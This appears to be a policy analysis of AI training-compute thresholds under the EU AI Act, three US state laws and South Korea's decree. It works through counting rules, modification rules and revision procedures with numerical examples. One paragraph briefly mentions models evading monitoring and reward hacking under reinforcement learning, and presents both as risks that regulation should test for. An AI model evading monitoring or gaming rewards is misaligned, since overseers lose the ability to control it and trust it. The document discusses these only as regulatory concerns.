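Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it is used. Each token the invented model writes takes about 8 × 10^11 operations. A direct answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 4 × 10^14 operations, and an answer that follows 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 100 times as many. The model may solve problems with the added reasoning that it cannot solve directly, but its training compute is the same in both cases. A developer's pre-release report therefore gives little indication of what a customer with a large budget could later get out of the model. Cost limits who can run the model this way, at least until prices fall.

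Research uses more compute than before. Transformer reports that the big AI companies run many experiments to find the best training recipe before they commit to a long training run. Those experiments help make the final model good, but a threshold that applies to one model's training does not normally include them.

Estimates of how companies divide their compute vary widely. Kumar and Manning assume that training released models took about 40% of AI compute in 2024 and will take 30% by 2027, with the rest going to research and to serving users. They also cite an economic model from Epoch AI in which training takes 90% in 2024 and 70% in 2028. The share falls in both estimates. If it falls faster than expected, fewer models will cross the fixed thresholds, but this will not mean AI has become less capable.

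Kaplan concludes that no single pre-training number is enough to contain the risks. He would combine tests of finished models, including whether they can evade monitoring, with independent auditors working inside the companies and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also warns that limiting pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. A reporting threshold carries less of this danger, because a developer that crosses it only has to file a report. Most of Kaplan's measures require a finished or nearly finished model, so they cannot replace the early notice that made compute attractive to governments.

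### Reliance on figures from the companies

All these estimates, like the regulators, depend on what developers choose to disclose. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to check a reported compute figure. Officials also cannot confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant run, or that it has not avoided the threshold through distillation or by splitting its training between jurisdictions with separate reporting rules. Ansari credits the 2023 US order with showing that compute reporting is workable, but the evidence for this is limited because BIS conducted only one survey under the order.

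Outside estimates of training compute can reveal only large errors. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of three, its "likely" ones to within a factor of ten and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. A model with a "likely" estimate of 3 × 10^25 operations could therefore have used anywhere from 3 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, to 3 × 10^26, which is above the American one. Of the 33 models on its list, Epoch AI identifies only Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection AI, as having a total that the developer announced directly.

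Where developers publish too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often estimates a model's compute from its test scores, based on how much compute such scores normally require. On models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Because it assumes the disputed relationship between compute and ability, its estimates cannot serve as evidence that compute predicts ability. The method also tends to overestimate the compute of developers with unusually efficient methods, because it attributes their high scores to more compute. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. A regulator that relied on test scores to check companies' reports might therefore challenge a correct figure from an efficient developer, and accept a figure that was too low from a developer whose large training run had produced a mediocre model.

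## 2025 to 2026: the EU applies its threshold and considers revising it

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with the systemic-risk threshold still at 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, interpreted those duties and introduced two compute thresholds that are not in the Act. One helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and the other whether a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own. The guidelines also explain what a developer has to count towards 10^25. By the end of July, France and Germany were pressing for a higher systemic-risk threshold.

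### The 10^23 line for general-purpose models

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, but sets no numerical threshold. As a rough guide, its preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should qualify. The Commission turned this into an "indicative criterion", under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a written prompt. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model has systemic risk.

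To choose the number, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, according to the 6ND formula.

The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the number because the draft's examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it decided were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

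Training a model past even the higher threshold, 10^23 operations, costs only about $126,000 in chip rental, based on the figures in the first section. The Stack, a technology news site, cited an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be, compared with just over 30 above 10^25. The threshold is also only a guide. A model trained with 10^24 operations does not count as general-purpose if it only transcribes speech well, and an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 can still count.

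### What counts towards 10^25

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, the developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating its parameters. To determine whether a model exceeds 10^25 operations, the developer has to use a broader, cumulative total, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Operations count equally at any numerical precision.

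| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the provider's later training | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges or starts from | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
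| Any other compute that directly contributes to parameter updates | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Evaluations and red-teaming |

The rule on discarded data could add a lot to the compute total for models trained with reinforcement learning. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100. The guidelines do not mention attempts made during reinforcement learning, but the same reasoning would cover them, including those the developer discards.

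The guidelines are more lenient about distillation. The 40-billion-parameter student model in the previous section's example stays well below the threshold because the compute used to train its teacher does not count toward the student's total. The US AI Diffusion Rule would have counted that compute if the teacher's weights and output were unpublished.

A developer could therefore train one very large model, keep it in-house and sell in Europe only models trained on its output. The Commission may still be able to regulate the large model, because it treats a model as being on the EU market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service. It is debatable whether generating training data for other models is such a process.

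Compute used after release also counts toward the threshold. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with its large pre-training run, and treats everything the provider later builds on that run as the same model. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, releases it, and then uses 6 × 10^23 on each of two updates. The second update brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, so the provider must notify the Commission about a model that customers may have been using for a year. Providers that expect to stay below the threshold therefore have to keep monitoring their compute. A notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider made it.

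### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies fine-tune models that others have trained, but the Act doesn't specify when they become providers themselves. Under the Commission's rule, a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of text takes more operations in a larger model, so a fixed number would have covered minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones.

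Suppose a company takes the invented 400-billion-parameter model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and trains it on another 2 trillion tokens. This takes 4.8 × 10^24 operations, an eighth of the original total, so the company does not become a provider. Because the original model has systemic risk, the cumulative count applies, and the company must also include the operations it used to generate any private data. If it used the model itself to write all 2 trillion tokens, that would add 1.6 × 10^24 operations and bring the modification to a sixth of the original total, which is still too little to make the company a provider.

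If the company does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, it must instead use a third of 10^25 as the threshold if the original has systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 if it does not.

| Situation | Modifier's threshold | Result of using 4.8 × 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows the original took 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | No new duties |
| The original's compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
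| The original's compute is unknown, and the Commission has raised the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Provider of an ordinary general-purpose model |

A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with much heavier duties. The last row shows a side effect of raising the main threshold. The invented model would normally leave the systemic-risk category, so a modifier that could not estimate the model's compute would become a provider after training it on only 14 billion tokens. The modifier's duties would be light, since an ordinary modifier only has to document its changes and the data it added.

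The consultation draft also covered modifications that push an ordinary model over 10^25 operations. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, a modifier would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if it knew, or could be expected to know, that the combined total exceeded the threshold. In the final version, the chapter on modifiers covers only changes to models that already have systemic risk. But under the annex, developers who start from existing weights should include the compute used to produce them, which seems to have the same effect. A company that added 3 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 would become a provider under the one-third rule, and its model's total would be 1.1 × 10^25.

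The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were large enough to meet the criterion in 2025. It expects more to do so as companies spend more compute on modifying models.

### Contesting the presumption

Article 52 is unclear about whether a provider can remove its model from the systemic-risk category by showing that the model has weak capabilities. The European Commission accepts that it can. Under the Act, systemic risks are specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities does not have those risks. This brings back something close to the Spanish presidency's plan of October 2023.

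The provider has to supply the evidence, and its arguments must be strong enough to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The evidence should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the provider notifies the Commission before training. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. If the developer of the invented model notified the Commission in December 2026 and showed that the model scored far below that year's leading models, it would have a reasonable case, though using nearly four times the threshold compute would count against it. Planned safeguards would not help, because the Commission sees them as a way to manage systemic risk that the model would still have.

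Because this procedure compares a model with the best current models, it can partly make up for an old threshold. But it helps providers much less than a higher threshold would. All the systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers a provider's arguments, and the Commission has no deadline for its decision. A provider that succeeds must also notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

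### Guidelines can change without a delegated act

The Commission opened its consultation on the guidelines on 22 April 2025. Less than three months later it published the final text, which set the threshold for general-purpose models ten times higher than the consultation had. Member states saw an earlier version through the AI Board on 30 June, but neither they nor Parliament could block the guidelines. The Commission can revise the 10^23 threshold or the one-third rule in the same way, and says it will review the guidelines when experience, technology or court rulings make this necessary.

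The Commission cannot use guidelines to change the 10^25 threshold, but it can change what counts towards it. If it counted the teacher model's training compute towards the student's total in distillation, the 40-billion-parameter student would go from less than half the threshold to more than four times it, without any amendment to the Act. This power is limited because the Act's preamble already requires developers to count pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A provider that disagrees with the Commission's counting rules could challenge them in that court, but would risk a fine if it lost.

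The 2025 text appears to be the only version so far. At the start of May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offered only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but it describes contents of the 2025 text, including the 10^23 threshold, so the law firm most likely got the dates wrong.

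### The attempt to revise 10^25

Companies and other groups could also comment on compute in the consultation on the guidelines. A submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asked the AI Office to allow some flexibility in how developers measure training compute and to support international standards. There is little public evidence of what systemic-risk threshold companies wanted, or that they asked for 10^26 in particular.

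At the end of July 2025, the journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms, a concern they had already raised in 2023. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models, supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already let providers contest their classification, so the experts may have wanted an easier or more clearly defined route. They may not have agreed with France and Germany on how high the threshold should be.

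The Commission planned to brief member states on an update to the threshold at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the update out of its wider project to simplify EU digital law, since it could change the threshold by delegated act. No public proposal followed that autumn.

In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on press coverage of an internal note. The note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk as a low priority. By 9 April the Commission had not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

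Postponing the other criteria makes the compute number more important. The legal test is capability, but the European Commission states that a provider has to notify it only about models that exceed 10^25 or result from a large modification of a model with high-impact capabilities. The Commission says this applies until a delegated act adds benchmarks or other indicators. The provider of a very efficient model below 10^25 could therefore be subject to all the systemic-risk duties without having to tell the Commission that the model exists. The Commission would have to find the model itself or rely on an alert from the scientific panel.

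Legislators could have changed the threshold themselves when they amended the Act in 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. It postpones the rules for high-risk systems and bans tools that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the rules for general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties, continue as planned. Neither this summary nor Mayer Brown's mentions a change to Article 51, which suggests that legislators left both the threshold and the Commission's power to amend it unchanged. That would fit the Commission's wish to handle the threshold separately.

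As of early December 2026, more than 14 months after the planned briefing, the Commission does not appear to have proposed or adopted a delegated act on the threshold. Its Joint Research Centre commissioned the study by Erben and colleagues and set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on how to classify models. The Commission drew on that pool's advice for the 2025 guidelines. The scientific panel started later. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported, shortly before enforcement began in August 2026, that the panel's 60 members had held their first meeting. The panel does not seem to have published any advice on the threshold.

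A simple increase to 10^26 has also become harder to justify. Going by Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026, the presumption would then miss most of that year's Claude models, including some that the category is meant to cover. France and Germany have a stronger argument about the burden on firms whose models exceed 10^25 but are far behind the leaders. An increase would help those firms, but the Commission would then need benchmarks or individual designations to keep efficient leading models in the category.

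### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, providers had duties but the Commission could not penalise them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to most, if not all, of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list.

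The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not imply that a company has broken the rules.

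The AI Office has grown. In early 2025, the German MEP Axel Voss counted about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on implementing the Act, and called for more than 200. In 2026, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of the two units for compliance and advanced-model risks at 71, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. Fortune (2026) puts the increase at 38 people, probably for the same posts.

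Some of this growth will go to new tasks. The Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, as well as those integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. Voss still cited the Office's "lack of capacities" that August, in an interview for Bertuzzi (2026), *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* The Office also plans to use outside specialists, partly because it must compete with AI companies for staff. Criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement continued into October, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

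If the threshold stays the same as more models exceed it, the AI safety unit has more models to supervise with the same staff. If about 70 models worldwide exceeded 10^25 by December 2026, as the rough projection in the previous section suggests, there would be nearly two for each member of the unit. The real workload is smaller because some of the models are not available in Europe and much of the supervision concerns companies, which are fewer than models.

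The Office can also choose which providers to examine first. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, says she wants it to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. That would reduce the strain on staff, but a company with a less capable model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold would still have to evaluate it and report serious incidents, and could still be fined.

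If many such companies contest their classification instead, the Office will have to assess the evidence for each model, show the provider a draft before any rejection and give reasons for its decision. Raising the threshold would avoid much of this work, but the Commission would then have more work identifying and designating efficient models below the new threshold one by one.

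## 2024 to 2026: state laws in the United States and South Korea's decree

While France and Germany were asking the Commission to raise the EU's threshold, governments elsewhere were adopting the higher American one. California, New York and Illinois have written 10^26 operations into their laws since President Trump revoked Biden's order, and South Korea has put the same figure in a presidential decree. All four combine it with other tests. Changing the figure takes a new law in the three states, while South Korea's government can change it without a vote in parliament. An earlier California bill would have let a state agency update the threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

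### SB 1047 and yearly updates by an agency

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined as models whose training used "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

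The duties were much heavier than those in Biden's order. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also had to hire an auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. Companies that operated large clusters had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

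SB 1047 required California's Government Operations Agency to update both compute figures by regulation by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve each regulation. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original figures would stay in force until it acted. Neither Biden's order nor the EU AI Act sets a deadline for updating its threshold.

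The agency had to make sure that the definition covered models with a significant risk of causing critical harm. Because that level of danger is fixed, the agency would have had reason to lower the compute thresholds as training methods improved. But the cost test would have made lower thresholds almost useless, because the agency could not change the dollar amounts, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. At the chip price and utilisation used in the first section, $100 million buys about 7.9 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered the main threshold to 10^25, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would still have been exempt, because its training would have cost about $63 million.

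The cost test would also have raised the effective threshold every year without any decision by the agency. If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, the rate Epoch AI gives, $100 million buys about 1.2 × 10^26 operations after one year and about 2.6 × 10^26 after three. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then be covered after one year but exempt after three. The bill's yearly inflation adjustment to the dollar amount would have raised the threshold a little further.

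### Governor Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

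Sara Hooker had made a similar case against compute thresholds two months earlier. The agency's power to lower the compute figure would have partly addressed this objection, but the cost test removed most of that power. Newsom's objection therefore applied more strongly to the cost test than to the compute figure.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a law with the same compute figure. It mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents, and it does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model. His two decisions are consistent with Heim and Koessler's view that compute alone justifies only light duties, though he may also have had other reasons for changing his position.

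### SB 53 and the $500 million revenue test

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) repeats SB 1047's wording on compute but applies it only to foundation models, which it defines as trained on broad data, general in output and adaptable to many tasks. The compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A foundation model that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model. The Act does not mention synthetic data or the compute used to train or run a teacher model.

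The Act uses a revenue test instead of a cost test. A "large frontier developer" is a "frontier developer" that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before releasing a frontier model | Publish basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summarise assessments of catastrophic risk |
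| Safety framework | Not required | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from using models internally | No regular report | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
| Civil penalty under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The Act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

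The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the revenue test protects small businesses from fines under the Act, including those able to train very powerful models. Suppose a start-up with $3 billion from investors and $40 million in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but the state cannot fine it under the Act for failing to do so. Its employees can still sue if it punishes them for raising safety concerns. A laboratory with the same revenue but owned by a large technology company would be a large frontier developer, because its parent's revenue would count.

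The Act can cover a developer before it covers the developer's model, because the definition of a developer includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use enough compute. The definition also seems to exclude most companies that fine-tune other developers' models, since it covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute. For example, a company that adds 10^24 operations to an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 has itself used far less than the required amount.

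In SB 53's findings, the legislature partly concedes Newsom's earlier point about small models. The findings state that models from smaller companies, or from developers behind the leaders, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that this may require further legislation. For now, the Act encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their models below the threshold. Its whistleblower rules also protect safety staff who report dangers from such models, if their employer is a frontier developer.

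If Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure is accurate, most of the Claude models it released that year were not frontier models under California's SB 53. The law would not have required Anthropic to publish a transparency report for those models or to tell the state about a serious incident involving them.

### The California Department of Technology can only recommend changes

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review three definitions each year: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must report to the legislature on whether and how to update them, but it cannot change them itself. The enacted text makes the report compulsory, although a California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes it as guidance the department "may offer".

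The review under the Act has a different purpose from SB 1047's. The definition of a frontier model has to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", rather than those that pose a particular level of danger. Growing training runs would normally be a reason to raise the threshold, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some leading models now fall below 10^26, which is a reason to lower it or add another test.

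The department must also consider whether:

- developers can tell before training or release whether the Act will apply to them;
- the definitions are simple to apply;
- people outside the company can check the result.

Compute thresholds fit these criteria better than capability tests do, although outsiders can seldom check a compute figure precisely. The department must also consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendations with that definition as far as the Act's purposes allow.

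The department's first report to the legislature is due by January 1, 2027. It is unclear whether the department had submitted anything by early December 2026.

A recommendation would become law only if the legislature passed a bill and the governor signed it. SB 53 took almost nine months, from its introduction on January 7, 2025, to Newsom's signature. On the same timetable, a bill introduced in January 2027 would become law that autumn and normally take effect in January 2028. The legislature could speed this up with a two-thirds majority.

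California's agencies have more power over how developers report incidents. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, can issue a regulation that lets developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. This version was closer to SB 1047. According to the National Law Review, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from larger ones.

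Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature on the main points of the amendments. Legislators introduced them on January 6, 2026, and she signed them less than three months later, on March 27, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

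The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier version and copies California's definition of a frontier model word for word, including the rule on later training. It also adopts the $500 million revenue test and drops the cost test.

New York also dropped its rule on distilled models, so a small model trained on a frontier model's output now counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The changes made New York's law more consistent with California's, but the dropped rule had addressed one of the main ways developers can build capable models with little training compute.

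Most of the duties also match California's, but developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act. *Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026) allows the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and to consider further reporting or publication requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this power broad, but it probably does not allow the office to change the threshold. The section does not mention changing definitions, and another section limits the Act to frontier models. A rule that imposed duties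 on developers of models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would conflict with that limit.

The office might still influence which models the Act covers by issuing a rule on how to measure compute. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 1.5 × 10^25 to generate some of its training data. The Act doesn't specify whether generating data is part of "the original training run". If the office decided it was, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 and the model would be covered. A New York court could reject a rule that departed too far from the Act's wording. The European Commission has similar influence through its guidelines.

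From January 1, 2028, the office must also report annually to the governor and legislative leaders, including "recommended updates to this article, if any". New York's law sets no criteria for these recommendations and, unlike California's, does not require the office to review the threshold specifically.

### Illinois's SB 315

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law also requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets the same maximum fines as New York's law.

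The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model in the same words as the other two states' laws and uses the same revenue test. Starting January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

Its definition of a frontier developer differs slightly from California's. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", but does not mention the compute that the person has used or intends to use. A company that fine-tunes a model above the threshold could argue that the small amount of compute it used does not meet those specifications. The state could argue that it does, because the count also includes the original training run. This could matter to a large company that adapts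 open models but has never trained a frontier model from scratch.

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security runs the scheme. It can decide the form of the disclosure statements and name federal standards that developers may follow instead, but the Act gives it no power to change the threshold by rule. From January 1, 2029, it must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with any recommended updates to the Act.

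Illinois legislators had also considered a parallel bill with a more specific review, the *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026). It would have directed the state's Department of Innovation and Technology to recommend updates to the definitions, much as California's law does. The Senate sent the bill back to committee in May 2026.

### What happens if one state changes its threshold

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model for state regulation, while Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of a growing patchwork. The laws largely share definitions but differ on deadlines, fees and audits. A developer can currently use one compute calculation to decide which of its models are frontier models in all three states.

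It could no longer do so if one state changed its number. The laws also reach well beyond the companies based in each state. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, notes that they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which in practice includes every major frontier developer in the world. The effect of a change would depend on its direction:

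| Change in California only | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered to 10^25 | A model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations | Covered in California, but not in New York or Illinois |
| Raised to 10^27 | A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | No longer covered in California, but still covered in New York and Illinois |

One state could therefore extend the basic duties to more models across the country, because a safety framework or transparency report published for California is available to everyone. Exempting models in practice would require the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois all to act. If only California raised its threshold, a developer with a model at 3 × 10^26 operations would still have to publish nearly the same documents for the other two states.

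Developers would also have to keep separate lists of frontier models. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, a company's safety framework would have to cover its models above 10^25 there, while the yearly audit in Illinois would still cover only models above 10^26. A single published framework could satisfy both laws, but the company would have to make clear which commitments applied to which models, because it could be fined for breaking its own framework.

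The staggered review dates make it harder for the three states to change their thresholds together. The first recommendations are due in California by January 2027, in New York a year later and in Illinois a year after that. Even if the three agencies agreed on a new threshold, they might not all recommend it until 2029, and each legislature would still have to pass its own bill. None of the laws requires its agency to coordinate with the other states. A federal law that overrode all three would avoid the problem.

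### South Korea puts the figure in a presidential decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 32 of the Act imposes safety duties on AI trained with a large amount of compute, but leaves the amount to the decree. The president signed the decree, Presidential Decree No. 36053, on January 21, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026).

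The Ministry of Science and ICT's draft decree set the threshold at "not less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations" of cumulative training compute (Chambers, *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, 2025). The ministry cited the American standard of 10²⁶ and advances in the technology as its reasons. Under the draft, a system also had to meet criteria set by the minister, based on the state of AI technology and the degree of risk. In December 2025, Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the ministry would keep the decree largely as drafted.

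A filing of August 24, 2026 by the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, lists three conditions in the final rules. A system must meet all of them:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

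Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) mentions only the compute condition, which makes the duties seem broader than they are.

The second condition, like the EU's capability test, compares a system with the best technology of the day, so an older model could leave the category without any change to the decree. But an efficient new model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would stay outside the category, however dangerous, because it must also meet the compute condition. The EU can designate such a model individually, whereas South Korea would have to lower its compute threshold.

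A company whose system meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the minister. Chambers puts the maximum fine for ignoring an order to correct a violation at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry has promised a period of lenient enforcement.

In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model yet met the 10^26 standard, although the government expected some to meet it soon. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI had released seven months earlier, used 4.6 × 10^26 operations. South Korean officials may not have accepted outside estimates as proof, or they may have been referring to the other conditions.

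### How South Korea can change the number and the counting rule

The South Korean government can change the compute figure by amending the decree. The ministry drafts the amendment and invites public comments, the cabinet considers it, and the president signs it. For the original decree, The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported a 40-day comment period that began on November 12, 2025. The president signed the decree 70 days after the comment period began. The ministry had been consulting on a first draft since September, so the whole process took about four and a half months.

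Amending the decree can be quicker. On May 21, 2026, the ministry proposed changes to parts of the decree other than the compute threshold, such as support for people with little access to AI, and planned for them to take effect two months later, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The threshold was still 10^26 that August.

More detailed rules are in a notice, which the minister can issue without the president's signature. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes an early draft that combined the compute threshold with criteria based on risk. The notice was still a draft in August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect.

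The draft that the Business Software Alliance reviewed counts all computation related to training, including fine-tuning and data preparation, but lets companies leave out operations that did not substantially contribute to the system's performance. The Alliance objected that the draft did not explain what a substantial contribution was. A company whose total was 1.05 × 10^26 operations could try to get below the threshold by arguing that a twentieth of them did not contribute substantially.

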